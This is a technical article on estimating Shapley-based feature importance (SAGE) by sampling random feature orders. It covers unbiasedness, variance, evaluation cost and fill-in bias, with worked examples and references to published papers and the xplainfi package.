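# Permutation Estimators for Shapley-Based Feature Importance: Coalition Sampling, Evaluation Cost, Early Stopping and Uncertainty

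## Shapley importance scores and why they need 2^p evaluations

Shapley-based feature importance methods divide a predictive model's performance among its input variables, or features. They use a rule that Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s in cooperative game theory, which studies how players who earn something together might share it fairly. In the machine-learning version, the features are the players and the model's accuracy is what they earn.

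Exact Shapley scores depend on how well the model performs with every subset of its features. With p features there are 2^p subsets, so except in small problems people estimate the scores, often by adding features one at a time in random orders. Interpreting these estimates requires a careful definition of the exact scores.

### From a model to a game

Shapley importance scores are computed from a fitted model, a loss and a test set. The loss measures how far a prediction is from the true outcome; squared error is a common choice for numerical outcomes. The test set contains rows that were not used to fit the model. The average loss over those rows measures the performance of the whole model, and the aim is to determine how much each feature contributed to that performance.

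When features overlap or interact, we can't reliably measure a feature's importance by how much predictions worsen when it is removed from the full set, or by how much they improve when it is used alone instead of no features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, describe two perfectly correlated features that both carry a strong signal. Removing either one doesn't worsen predictions, because the other supplies the same information, so both look useless. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give an example where testing each feature alone fails: an outcome that equals 1 exactly when one of two coin flips, but not both, comes up heads. Neither flip helps predict the outcome by itself, but the two together determine it.

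The Shapley approach considers a feature's contribution to every possible coalition of the other features. A coalition is a subset S of the p features. The model can use the values of the features in S, and the rest count as absent. A value function v assigns a number to each coalition, in this case the amount by which the loss falls when the features in S become available. The marginal contribution of feature j to a coalition S that lacks it is the gain from adding it, v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S).

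Here is a small made-up game with three features:

| Coalition | Value v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 10 |
| 1, 3 | 4 |
| 2, 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 |

Features 1 and 2 are worth 4 and 2 separately and 10 together, and feature 3 never changes the value. Scoring each feature by the drop in value when only that feature is removed from the full set gives 8, 6 and 0, which add up to 14 instead of 10. Scoring each feature by its value alone gives 4, 2 and 0, which add up to only 6. Both totals are off by 4 because features 1 and 2 are worth 4 more together than separately, and the first method counts this extra value twice while the second leaves it out.

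### The Shapley value in two forms

The Shapley value of a feature is a weighted average of its marginal contributions. Write s for the number of features in S. In its subset form the formula reads

φ_j = Σ (over all S without j) s! (p − s − 1)! / p! × ( v(S with j) − v(S) )

With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one feature and 1/3 for the coalition of two. So the exact scores in the example are

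φ_1 = 1/3 × (4 − 0) + 1/6 × (10 − 2) + 1/6 × (4 − 0) + 1/3 × (10 − 2) = 6

φ_2 = 1/3 × (2 − 0) + 1/6 × (10 − 4) + 1/6 × (2 − 0) + 1/3 × (10 − 4) = 4

and φ_3 = 0, since all four of feature 3's marginal contributions are zero. The calculation uses every one of the eight coalitions.

The factorials look arbitrary until one sees the ordering form. Put the features in some order and add them one at a time to an empty coalition, crediting each feature with the rise in v at the moment it enters. Do this for all p! orders and take the plain average:

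φ_j = 1/p! × Σ (over all orders) ( v(features before j, plus j) − v(features before j) )

| Order of entry | Credit to 1 | Credit to 2 | Credit to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The two forms agree because of a counting argument. For a coalition S of s features that doesn't include feature j, there are s! ways to arrange the members of S before j and (p − s − 1)! ways to arrange the remaining features after it. The marginal contribution of j to S therefore appears in s! (p − s − 1)! of the p! orders, and dividing by p! gives the weight in the subset form. Covert and colleagues use the probabilistic version of this argument in their proof that SAGE sampling converges. In a random order, feature j is equally likely to land in any of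 the p positions, and given its position, every set of the right size is equally likely to come before it. A random order therefore produces coalitions with the correct weights.

Shapley values have four properties that no other rule combines. Efficiency means that the scores add up to v(all features) minus v(none). In each row of the table, each credit starts from the value where the previous one ended, so the credits always sum to 10. Symmetry means that two features with the same marginal contribution to every coalition get the same score. The dummy property gives zero to a feature that never adds anything, like feature 3. Linearity means that if one game is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores. Because a test-set loss is an average over rows, linearity allows the game for the whole test set to split into one small game per test row.

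Some statisticians doubt that these are the right properties to want. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, report the complaint that a Shapley value combines so many coalitions that its size has no tangible meaning, such as a percentage of explained variance. They also object that forcing the scores to add up may distort them when features correlate or interact. The first complaint is fair. As for the second, the constraint is useful in the example because without it there is no settled way to assign the joint bonus of 4.

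### SAGE

Everything so far holds for any value function. SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, is the choice that Covert and colleagues proposed for measuring a model's performance over a whole dataset:

v(S) = E( loss(f_none, Y) ) − E( loss(f_S(X_S), Y) )

Here E is an average over the data, Y is the true outcome, and f_S is the restricted model, which averages the full model's predictions while the features in S keep their observed values and the others vary. With no features, f_none is the mean prediction, so v(none) is 0 and v(all) is the model's total improvement over always predicting that mean. For each row, f_S averages the predictions first, and the loss is then computed on that average.

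Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, stress that SAGE holds the full fitted model fixed for every subset, whereas some other Shapley scores refit it for each coalition. SAGE therefore describes the data only as well as the model does. If the model is the best possible one, all the scores are zero or positive, and v(S) has a direct interpretation. Under cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, it is the mutual information between the outcome and the features in S. Under squared error, it is the variance in the outcome that those features explain.

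An ordinary model has no such guarantee, and a feature that misleads it can score below zero. This is sometimes useful for finding data errors. When Covert and colleagues corrupted a bank marketing dataset by shifting the month column by one, the SAGE value for month was much lower than on clean validation data, which identified the corrupted column.

### Filling in the absent features

A fitted model needs a value for every input, so letting "the others vary" requires deciding where the values of the absent features come from.

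Conditional filling-in draws the absent features from their distribution given the known ones. If a row's known age is 22, the filled-in years of work experience should be plausible for someone of that age. Marginal filling-in ignores the known values and draws the absent features from their overall distribution. In practice, that means copying them from other rows of the data, called background samples, and averaging the resulting predictions. This is much simpler, but it can pair age 22 with thirty years of experience.

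Covert and colleagues define SAGE with the conditional distribution but use the marginal one in their experiments, and they call the unrealistic feature combinations this produces an undesirable property. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) describes marginal sampling as the standard formulation, since exact conditional sampling is intractable. Marginal SAGE does not converge to conditional SAGE with more computation. Covert and colleagues note in their supplement that marginal sampling changes the underlying game, so the algorithm converges to the Shapley values of a different value function. Sarpong and Commey (2026) add in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent.

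An example in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) quantifies the gap. The model is f = 2x1 + x3, so it ignores x2. The features are normal with variance 1, and x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.8. The outcome is the model's own output, and the loss is squared error. Feature x3 is independent of the others and scores 1 either way, so the gap involves only x1 and x2.

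Under conditional filling-in, knowing x1 alone is worth 4, the variance of 2x1. Knowing x2 alone is worth 2.56, because the best guess for x1 is then 0.8 times x2, which recovers 64% of the 4. Knowing both is worth 4. So x1 scores 2.72, the average of 4 (entering before x2) and 1.44 (entering after), and x2 scores 1.28, the average of 2.56 and 0. Under marginal filling-in, x2 alone is worth nothing, because the filled-in values of x1 don't depend on it, so x1 scores 4 and x2 scores 0. With x3 included, both sets of scores add up to 5, because the two games have the same values for the empty and full coalitions, though they differ on coalitions in between.

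Reyero Lobo and colleagues hold that a feature should score zero exactly when it offers no information about the outcome beyond what the other features offer. Marginal SAGE meets this requirement under standard assumptions and conditional SAGE does not, so they worry that conditional scores will lead scientists to false discoveries. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen disagree, at least for some questions. In their example, the outcome is Z times W plus noise, and a third feature, Q, is a proxy for Z with correlation ρ. Q adds nothing once Z and W are known, but it improves the prediction when W is available and Z is not, so it receives a score of ρ²/6. They do not consider this shared credit an error, and they think Shapley importance suits cases where several correlated measurements capture the same thing.

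Each position seems right for a different use. Someone choosing which measurements to drop wants redundant features to score zero, but someone asking which features carry predictive information does not. The choice also matters for fairness. As Covert and colleagues observe, marginal filling-in can give a sensitive attribute such as race a score of zero even when the model relies on zip code, which correlates with it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues are surely right that ranking the two kinds of score against each other makes little sense. Random orders work for either game, because an order determines only which coalitions to evaluate, not how to fill in the features outside the coalition.

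### Two scores that are easy to confuse with SAGE

SHAP, the better-known application of Shapley values to machine learning, explains single predictions. For one row x, the value of a coalition S is the model's expected prediction given the features in S, and the scores add up to the difference between the prediction for that row and the average prediction. SHAP doesn't use the true outcome. People often turn it into a global measure by averaging the absolute scores over many rows, but the result is on the scale of predictions, not losses, as Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) point out in *xplainfi*, a paper on an R package for importance scores.

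The difference between SHAP and SAGE is clear when a model is wrong. Suppose the model's prediction is x1, a standard normal feature, and the outcome is unrelated noise with mean zero. The average absolute SHAP score of x1 is about 0.8, because x1 determines every prediction. Its SAGE score under squared error is −1, because using x1 makes the predictions worse than a constant guess. Since Shapley values are linear, SAGE scores can be computed by replacing the prediction with the negative loss on each row, computing Shapley values row by row, and averaging them.

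Permutation feature importance can be confused with permutation-based Shapley estimation, mostly because of its name. It shuffles one column of the test data, leaves the other columns and the model unchanged, and records how much the loss rises. "Permutation" here means a rearrangement of the values in a column, whereas in Shapley estimation it means an order in which features enter a coalition.

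Permutation importance and SAGE also measure different quantities, because shuffling only tests what happens when a feature is removed from the full set. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, the outcome and x1 are independent standard normal variables, x2 is an exact copy of x1, and the model predicts x1 − x2. The prediction is always 0, so the mean squared error is 1. Shuffling x1 stops the two features from cancelling and raises the error to 3. Permutation importance for x1 is therefore 2, although x1 is independent of the outcome. SAGE gives both features zero. With conditional filling-in, every coalition has value 0. With marginal filling-in, either feature alone has value −1 and the pair has value 0, so x1 contributes −1 when it enters first and +1 when it enters second, which averages to 0.

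### How fast the work grows

Every coalition affects the exact scores. If v(2, 3) in the three-feature game were 3 instead of 2, feature 1 would lose 1/3 of a point and features 2 and 3 would gain 1/6 each. An exact calculation therefore can't skip any coalition unless we know something about v in advance. Occasionally we do. For a linear model with independent features of variance 1, scored as in Gnasso's example, each feature's score is its squared coefficient, so coefficients of 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 give scores of 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Neural networks and large tree ensembles have no formula that simple.

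The table shows what full enumeration means, assuming a computer that evaluates a thousand coalitions per second.

| Features p | Coalitions, 2^p | Time needed | Orders, p! |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | under a hundredth of a second | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second | 3.6 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes | 2.4 × 10^18 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | about 36,000 years | 3.0 × 10^64 |

A thousand evaluations per second is optimistic, too, because a single v(S) is an average loss over the whole test set, with many filled-in copies of each row. Fifty features is also not a lot. The MNIST images of handwritten digits, one of the datasets that Covert and colleagues used, have 784 pixels as features, and 2^784 has 237 digits.

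Going through all the orders would take even more work, as the last column shows. But the ordering form expresses the score as an equally weighted average over orders, which a random sample of orders is enough to estimate. The weights in the subset form make this harder to see.

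## The permutation estimator, step by step

The permutation estimator averages marginal contributions over m randomly drawn orders instead of all p! of them. It works like this:

1. Set a running total to zero for each feature.
2. Draw a random order of the p features, giving all p! orders the same chance.
3. Start with the empty coalition and its value, v(none).
4. Add the next feature in the order and evaluate v for the enlarged coalition.
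5. Subtract the previous value from the new one, and add the difference to the running total of the feature that has just entered.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until every feature is in.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until you have used m orders, then divide each total by m.

*Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) contains pseudocode for the same procedure for cooperative games in general. Four draws in the three-feature game from the previous section might turn out as follows.

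| Order drawn | Values of v along the way | Credit to 1 | Credit to 2 | Credit to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 10, 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0, 4, 4, 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 4, 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 4, 10, 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The exact scores are 6, 4 and 0, so this sample underestimates feature 1 by 1 and overestimates feature 2 by 1.

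Each order yields a contribution for every feature. Most of the values computed are used twice, once as the value after a feature enters and once as the value before the next one does. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* that this reuse halves the work compared with evaluating both ends of every marginal contribution separately.

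### Why the estimate is unbiased

An estimator is unbiased if its average over all possible random draws equals the exact quantity. The main step in proving this for the permutation estimator is finding the probability that a given coalition S is the set of features before feature j in a random order.

As the previous section noted, feature j is equally likely to land in any of the p positions, and every set of the right size is then equally likely to come before it. If S has s features, its size comes up with probability 1/p, and there are (p − 1)! / ( s! (p − s − 1)! ) sets of that size. So

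P(S comes before j) = 1/p × s! (p − s − 1)! / (p − 1)! = s! (p − s − 1)! / p!

This is the weight of S in the subset form of the Shapley value. The expected contribution of j in a single random order is therefore φ_j, and an average of m such contributions has the same expectation. This holds for any m, even m = 1, and for any value function, because the derivation does not depend on v.

The proof also implies that a Shapley value can be computed by taking the mean gain at each coalition size, then averaging over sizes. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) write the formula in this form in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, when they divide credit among the owners of pooled datasets. In the toy game, feature 1 gains 4 when it enters first, an average of 6 when it enters second (8 after feature 2, 4 after feature 3), and 8 when it enters last. Its Shapley value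 is the average of 4, 6 and 8, which is 6.

Building coalitions by flipping a coin for each of the other features generally estimates something other than the Shapley value. With 50 features, the probability that fewer than 10 of the other 49 come before feature j in a random order is 10/50, or 20%. With coin flips, the probability that a coalition contains fewer than 10 of them is about 5 in a million, because nearly all the coalitions contain close to half of the features. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, while coin flips would give almost no weight to what a feature adds when few others are known.

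### The contributions add up in every order

Call the features in the order drawn a, b, c and so on. Their contributions are

v(a) − v(none), then v(a, b) − v(a), then v(a, b, c) − v(a, b), and so on up to v(all).

The sum telescopes, meaning the intermediate values cancel and leave v(all) − v(none), so every row in the three-feature game totals 10.

The estimates therefore satisfy the efficiency property exactly after any number of orders, even when the individual scores are far off. This is useful for presenting results, but a correct total is not evidence that enough orders have been sampled. In the table, the total was correct while the top two features were tied.

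Software for explaining single predictions relies on the same cancellation. According to the documentation of SHAP's permutation explainer, going through a complete order guarantees that the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline.

### How much the estimates vary

Let σ_j² be the variance of feature j's contribution across random orders. The m orders are drawn independently, so the average contribution has variance σ_j²/m and standard deviation σ_j/√m. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders.

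In the toy game, feature 1 contributes 4 in half of the orders and 8 in the other half. Its mean is 6 and every draw is 2 away from the mean, so σ is 2. An average over 100 orders has a standard deviation of 0.2, and getting down to 0.02 would take 10,000 orders. (The toy game has only six orders, so nobody would sample it, but the arithmetic is the same in a game with 50 features.)

The fixed total also links the errors of different features. If one feature receives more in some order, the others must receive less between them. Write D_j for feature j's contribution in a random order. The sum of all the D's is a constant, and a constant has zero covariance with anything, so

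Var(D_j) + Σ (over all k other than j) Cov(D_j, D_k) = 0

The covariances between feature j and the other features sum to minus the variance of feature j. Individual pairs can still have a positive covariance if other pairs offset it. In a game where all features play identical roles, every pair has correlation −1/(p − 1), or about −0.02 with 50 features.

The toy game is at the other extreme. Feature 3 always gets 0, so the contributions of features 1 and 2 always sum to 10 and have a correlation of −1. The difference D_1 − D_2 is −2 in half of the orders and 6 in the other half. Its mean is 2, which is correct, but its standard deviation is 4 per order. Treating the two estimates as independent would combine their per-order standard deviations of 2 into about 2.8, making the ranking look more certain than it is. With ten orders, the estimates rank feature 2 above feature 1 about 5% of the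 time.

In a weighted voting game, each player has a number of votes, and a coalition has value 1 if its votes reach a quota and 0 otherwise. Along any order, exactly one player turns a losing coalition into a winning one and gets all the credit. *Monte Carlo Methods for Calculating Shapley-Shubik Power Index in Weighted Majority Games* (Ushioda, Tanaka and Matsui, 2021) uses the fact that the total credits after m random orders follow a multinomial distribution, like the counts from m rolls of a loaded die. The covariance between the credits of players j and k in one order is therefore −φ_j φ_k, where φ_j is player j's Shapley value. In one of the paper's examples, four players have 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes and the quota is 50. Their exact Shapley values are 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12, and the correlation between the credits of the two largest players is about −0.49.

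### From voting power to single predictions

The method began with the study of voting. According to Mitchell and colleagues, Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley used Monte Carlo techniques, which make estimates from random draws, to analyze the US Electoral College in 1960. Their memorandum, *Values of Large Games, IV*, treated presidential elections as a game in which the states are players with different numbers of votes. Mann and Shapley (1962), in *Values of Large Games, VI*, solved a 51-player version exactly with a different technique. In both the sampled and exact results, the Electoral College favored the larger states.

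In *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009), Javier Castro, Daniel Gómez and Juan Tejada presented a version of the method for any cooperative game in which the value of a single coalition can be computed in reasonable time. They also showed how to choose the number of orders for a desired error.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, then adapted it to explain single predictions of a classifier. To estimate feature j's contribution for a row x, they draw a random feature order and a random filler point from the space of possible feature values. They make two copies of the filler. In one, the features up to and including j take their values from x, and in the other only the features before j do. The difference between the model's two predictions is one sample, and the estimate is the average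 of m samples. This estimate is also unbiased, with variance σ²/m.

Unlike the design described above, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's draws separate orders for each feature. The contributions therefore no longer telescope, and the estimated scores need not add up to the total. However, separate orders make it possible to draw more samples for the features whose contributions vary most, an idea Štrumbelj and Kononenko raise but leave for later work.

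They also estimated how many samples the method might need. A contribution to a predicted probability lies between −1 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 1. At that maximum, getting 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the exact score takes about 65,000 samples per feature. The largest variance they observed for any feature in 23 datasets was 0.44, which would require fewer than 30,000. In their convergence tests on small synthetic datasets, about a thousand samples per feature gave a reasonably low error.

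### SAGE's sampling algorithm and its two theorems

Covert and colleagues carried the method over to SAGE, where the value function involves a loss averaged over a dataset. Their algorithm starts by computing the model's mean prediction over the data. In each iteration it draws one random row, with its outcome, and one random order of the features. The starting loss is the loss of the mean prediction on that row. Each time a feature enters, the algorithm fills in the absent features K times, averages the K predictions, computes the loss of that average on the same row, and credits the feature with the fall in loss. After m iterations it divides the totals by m. (Covert and colleagues write n for the iterations and m for the fill-ins.)

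Here is one iteration for a model f = 2x1 + x2, with independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, squared error, and an outcome equal to the model's own output. The SAGE scores are 4 and 1. Suppose the sampled row has x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. The outcome is 1 and the mean prediction is 0, so the starting loss is 1. If x1 enters first, the prediction becomes 2 and the loss stays at 1, so x1 gets 0. Adding x2 then reduces the loss to 0, so x2 gets 1. If x2 enters first, the prediction becomes −1 and the loss rises to 4, so x2 gets −3 and x1 gets 4. In both orders, the contributions add up to 1, the total improvement on this row. The SAGE scores add up to 5, the average improvement over all rows.

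Covert and colleagues prove two theorems about this procedure. Theorem 1 states that the estimates converge to the correct SAGE values as the number of iterations and K both go to infinity, provided that the dataset is arbitrarily large and the fill-in values come from the correct conditional distribution of the absent features given the known ones. The proof applies the law of large numbers to the average over fill-ins and to the average over iterations, and uses the argument about random orders given above.

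In practice the last three conditions hold only approximately, or not at all. With a finite dataset, the estimates converge to the scores for that dataset, and if features are filled in marginally, they converge to the marginal scores instead.

The condition on K is easy to overlook because Štrumbelj and Kononenko needed only one filler point per sample. Their value function is an average of predictions, and a single random prediction is an unbiased estimate of that average. SAGE computes the loss after averaging. With squared error, the noise left in an average of K predictions raises the expected loss by the variance of the filled-in predictions divided by K. This lowers the credit given to whichever feature enters first, since the mean prediction before it has no such noise, and raises the credit given to later features that reduce the noise.

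For f = 2x1 + x2 and K = 1, the expected scores for x1 and x2 are 5.5 and −0.5 instead of 4 and 1, so x2 appears harmful although it is useful. With K = 10, they are 4.15 and 0.85. With K = 512, the number of background rows Covert and colleagues used for three of their five datasets, the shift is about 0.003.

By Theorem 2, the variance of the estimates falls in proportion to 1/m. The proof applies the central limit theorem to independent iterations, and it holds for any K and any way of filling in the absent features. This variance measures the spread of the estimates around their expected value, which may not be the correct score. A run with K = 1 would converge to the wrong score, −0.5, at the same rate. Covert and colleagues use the variance to decide when to stop and to draw intervals around the scores, but neither the stopping rule nor the intervals can detect this error.

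### One row or the whole test set per order

In xplainfi, the R package by Burk and colleagues, each order requires much more computation. The source code, *Shapley Additive Global Importance (SAGE) Base Class*, computes the loss of each coalition over the entire test set, with 100 fill-ins per row by default. Each order then yields one contribution per feature, the difference between two average losses. The code keeps running sums of these contributions and their squares. To get the standard error, it computes the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, divides by m and takes the square root. Because the variance formula itself divides by m instead of m − 1, it underestimates the variance by about 10% on average with the default of ten orders.

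Both designs estimate the same scores, but their variances measure different things. A contribution from one random row and one random order varies for two reasons: the order changes, and the row changes. By the law of total variance,

variance with one row per order = variance between orders of the test-set average + average variance between rows within an order

The design in xplainfi keeps only the first term on the right, because averaging over all the rows removes the second.

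The model f = 2x1 + x2 makes the difference easy to see. Take a test set of 400 rows and a K large enough to ignore the fill-in noise. In the population, x1 adds 4 whichever feature enters first, so the order doesn't matter at all. In the test set the two features will have a small accidental correlation, which makes the order matter slightly. These are the approximate figures for x1:

| | One row per order | Whole test set per order |
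|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of one contribution | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| Standard error after 100 orders | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| Rows evaluated per order | 1 | 400 |

The standard error of 0.01 fairly describes how far the estimate is from the score averaged over every order on these 400 rows. But that score typically differs from the population value of 4 by about 0.3 because of which rows happened to be in the test set, and the variation between orders contains almost no information about this difference. The standard errors in xplainfi hold the test set fixed. According to the documentation in its source code, they also measure sampling error for a fixed trained model and don't reflect how the model would change with other training data.

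With one row per order, the standard error does include variation between rows. As long as m is much smaller than the test set, the algorithm mostly draws rows it hasn't used before, and the standard error is close to the real uncertainty about the population score. After 10,000 orders, however, the algorithm has drawn each of the 400 rows about 25 times. The standard error is then 0.06, but the estimate is still typically 0.3 away from the population score of 4. By that point the standard error measures the distance to the test-set score, as in xplainfi.

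The covariances also differ. When every order uses the whole test set, the contributions of x1 and x2 have a fixed sum, so with only two features their correlation is −1. With one row per order, the sum changes from row to row, and in this example the correlation is zero. The negative covariance from the telescoping sum therefore applies in full only when every order evaluates the same rows.

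## What an estimate costs in model evaluations

An order of p features passes through p + 1 coalitions, from the empty one to the full one. Every order starts at the empty coalition, so a program needs to evaluate that one only once. It then evaluates p more coalitions for each order. With m orders, the permutation estimator costs

1 + p·m

coalition evaluations. With 50 features and 100 orders, that is 5,001 evaluations, against 10,000 without the reuse of values described in the previous section.

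The full coalition is also the same in every order, so evaluating it only once reduces the total to 2 + (p − 1)·m evaluations. This saves about a quarter of the evaluations with four features, but only about 2% with 50.

### When exact enumeration is cheaper

Sampling makes sense because the 2^p coalitions are usually far too many to evaluate. When p is small, evaluating every coalition can take fewer model evaluations than sampling. The two methods take the same number when m = (2^p − 1)/p.

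| Features p | Sampling with 100 orders | All coalitions, 2^p | Break-even number of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 401 | 16 | 4 |
| 9 | 901 | 512 | 57 |
| 10 | 1,001 | 1,024 | 102 |
| 12 | 1,201 | 4,096 | 341 |
| 20 | 2,001 | 1,048,576 | 52,429 |

Enumerating every coalition takes fewer evaluations than sampling 100 orders for up to nine features, and about as many for ten. When the two take the same number, enumeration is better because it has no error from the random choice of orders. In the three-feature game, sampling four orders took 13 evaluations and gave features 1 and 2 a score of 5 each. Enumeration would have taken eight evaluations and given their exact scores of 6 and 4.

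Software and published studies often sample orders when evaluating every coalition would take fewer evaluations. mlr-org, the developer group that hosts xplainfi, uses 15 orders on four features in its guide to the package's SAGE functions. This takes 61 evaluations, although only 16 coalitions exist. The waste is harmless because the guide is only a demonstration. The simulation study by Yasenov and Adams-Cohen used at least 128 orders on ten features, which takes 1,281 evaluations, when 1,024 would have covered every coalition. Their stopping rule allowed up to 1,024 orders, which would take about ten times as many evaluations as enumeration.

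Known structure can also make exact scores feasible to compute when p is large. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen needed the true population scores for 50 features, which have too many coalitions (2^50) to evaluate one by one. They had built the outcome as a sum of terms with at most four features each, so by linearity they could treat each term as a separate game with at most 16 coalitions.

Tree-specific algorithms also use the structure of fitted ensembles, computing Shapley values for single predictions by following the branches instead of enumerating subsets. SHAP's *Benchmark XGBoost explanations* compares such an explainer with the exact and permutation explainers. These algorithms don't carry over directly to SAGE, because the loss of an averaged prediction is not a sum over trees.

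### From coalitions to predictions

One coalition evaluation can mean a great many predictions. In the design that evaluates the whole test set for every order, the program fills in the absent features K times for each of n rows, so an estimate takes about

(1 + p·m) · n · K

predictions. A benchmark by Burk and colleagues shows how quickly this adds up. They simulated 5,000 rows with four features, trained each model on two thirds of them and computed the scores on the remaining third, about 1,667 rows. They set m to at most 100 and K to 100. The formula gives 401 × 1,667 × 100, or about 67 million predictions.

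The actual number is closer to 50 million. According to a comment in *Shapley Additive Global Importance (SAGE) Base Class*, the package doesn't make K copies of the rows for the full coalition, which has no absent features to fill in. That leaves 301 coalitions at 166,700 predictions each, plus 100 passes over the test set with one prediction per row.

Enumerating all 16 coalitions would give the exact answer with about 2.5 million predictions, a twentieth as many. Burk and colleagues let the estimator stop early, but only after 20 orders. Even stopping at that minimum would take about 10 million predictions, four times as many as enumeration.

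Permutation feature importance needs far fewer predictions than either. With 50 shuffles per feature, as in the same benchmark, it takes 201 passes over the test set, or about 335,000 predictions.

The formula is different for the algorithm of Covert and colleagues, which uses one random row per order. The algorithm makes one pass over the data to get the mean prediction, then makes p·K predictions for each order. For their MNIST model, with 784 pixels and K = 128, that is about 100,000 predictions per order.

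### Storing coalitions

When every order uses the same rows, the same coalition often comes up again in a later order. A program can store each coalition's loss the first time and look it up afterwards. Each entry is a single number, so memory is rarely a problem. The saving depends on how often random orders repeat themselves, which follows from the number of coalitions of each size. For 100 orders the expected counts are:

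| Features p | Evaluations without storing | Distinct coalitions, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 401 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,001 | 481 |
| 20 | 2,001 | 1,686 |
| 50 | 5,001 | 4,780 |

Storing the model's output for each coalition halves the number of model evaluations at ten features and reduces it by about 4% at 50. With many features, most of the coalitions that repeat contain almost none or almost all of the features, because there are few such coalitions.

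With four features, 20 orders usually fill the store with all 16 values. The program should then stop sampling and apply the subset formula, which gives the exact scores. Further orders would only change how often the average counts each known value.

Version 1.1.0 of xplainfi, from February 2026, does not store coalitions for reuse. Comments in its source code describe the list of coalitions as unique, but the loop adds every coalition without checking for repeats. By default the package evaluates one order at a time, and no coalition repeats within an order, so finding repeats would require comparing coalitions across orders.

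Storing losses helps little when each feature order is evaluated on a single row. A stored loss can be reused only for the same row and coalition, and that pair rarely comes up again unless the dataset is very small.

### Spreading the work over rows

SAGE scores can also be found by explaining the loss on each row separately and averaging the results. Covert and colleagues compared this method with their own algorithm. For the row-by-row method, they measured how many iterations a single explanation needed to converge, ran that many for each row, and averaged over a growing number of rows. Both methods approached the same scores, but the row-by-row method took between 100 and 10,000 times as many model evaluations.

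The reason is a matter of where the variance comes from. Suppose the budget allows T passes, each taking one row through one order, and the program spends q of them on each row it visits. Let B be the variance between the exact scores of different rows, and W the average variance between orders within a row. Then T/q rows are in the average, and each row's estimate has variance B + W/q, so

variance of the average = (B + W/q) / (T/q) = (q·B + W) / T

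Raising q only makes this worse. If B and W are equal, 1,000 orders per row give a variance about 500 times higher than one order per row for the same budget. (The formula assumes that the dataset is much larger than the number of rows visited.)

Covert and colleagues acknowledge that a looser convergence rule for the single explanations would have narrowed the gap. The comparison is therefore fair for someone who wants only global scores. Someone who needs an accurate explanation of the loss for every row has to compute those explanations anyway, and can then average them without further model evaluations.

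The xplainfi design uses the whole test set in every order. For the same precision, this can take more or fewer model evaluations than using one row per order, depending on how much the order matters. Take a model f = x1·x2 with independent standard normal features, squared error, an outcome equal to the model's output and a test set of 400 rows. Feature x1 contributes nothing if it enters first and about 1 if it enters second. Its contribution therefore has a variance of 0.25 when each order covers the whole test set, and 4.25 when each order uses one row. The one-row design needs 17 times as many orders for the same precision, but each order takes 1/400 as many model evaluations, so it needs about 1/24 as many evaluations in total.

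The whole-test-set design is better for the additive model f = 2x1 + x2, where the order hardly matters. Based on the standard deviations in the previous section (6.3 with one row, 0.1 with 400), it needs about a tenth as many model evaluations for the same precision. Fitted neural networks and boosted trees usually contain interactions, which favors one row per order when there are too many features to enumerate.

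### What a larger K buys

As the previous section showed, a small K biases the scores under squared loss, however many orders a run uses. In Covert and colleagues' algorithm, which uses the mean prediction over all the data for the empty coalition, this bias moves credit between features. The effect is different in xplainfi because it uses background samples for the empty coalition too.

The size of the error is easy to calculate for an additive model f = g_1(x1) + … + g_p(xp) with independent features, when the outcome is the model's output plus unrelated noise with variance σ². Feature j's exact SAGE score is then τ_j², the variance of g_j.

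For a coalition S, the prediction error on a row has two parts besides the noise. Each absent feature contributes the difference between its actual g_j and the average of g_j over K background rows. The actual value has variance τ_j², and the background average has variance τ_j²/K. So

expected loss for S = σ² + (1 + 1/K) · Σ (over all j not in S) τ_j²

Adding feature j removes (1 + 1/K)·τ_j² from the loss no matter which features are already in. Every score is therefore 1 + 1/K times its correct value, which makes it double at K = 1, 10% too high at K = 10 and 1% too high at K = 100. For f = 2x1 + x2 and K = 10, xplainfi's design gives expected scores of 4.4 and 1.1 instead of 4 and 1. These keep the correct ranking and 4:1 ratio but sum to 5.5 instead of 5. Covert and colleagues' algorithm gives 4.15 and 0.85, which sum to 5 but have a ratio of about 4.9:1.

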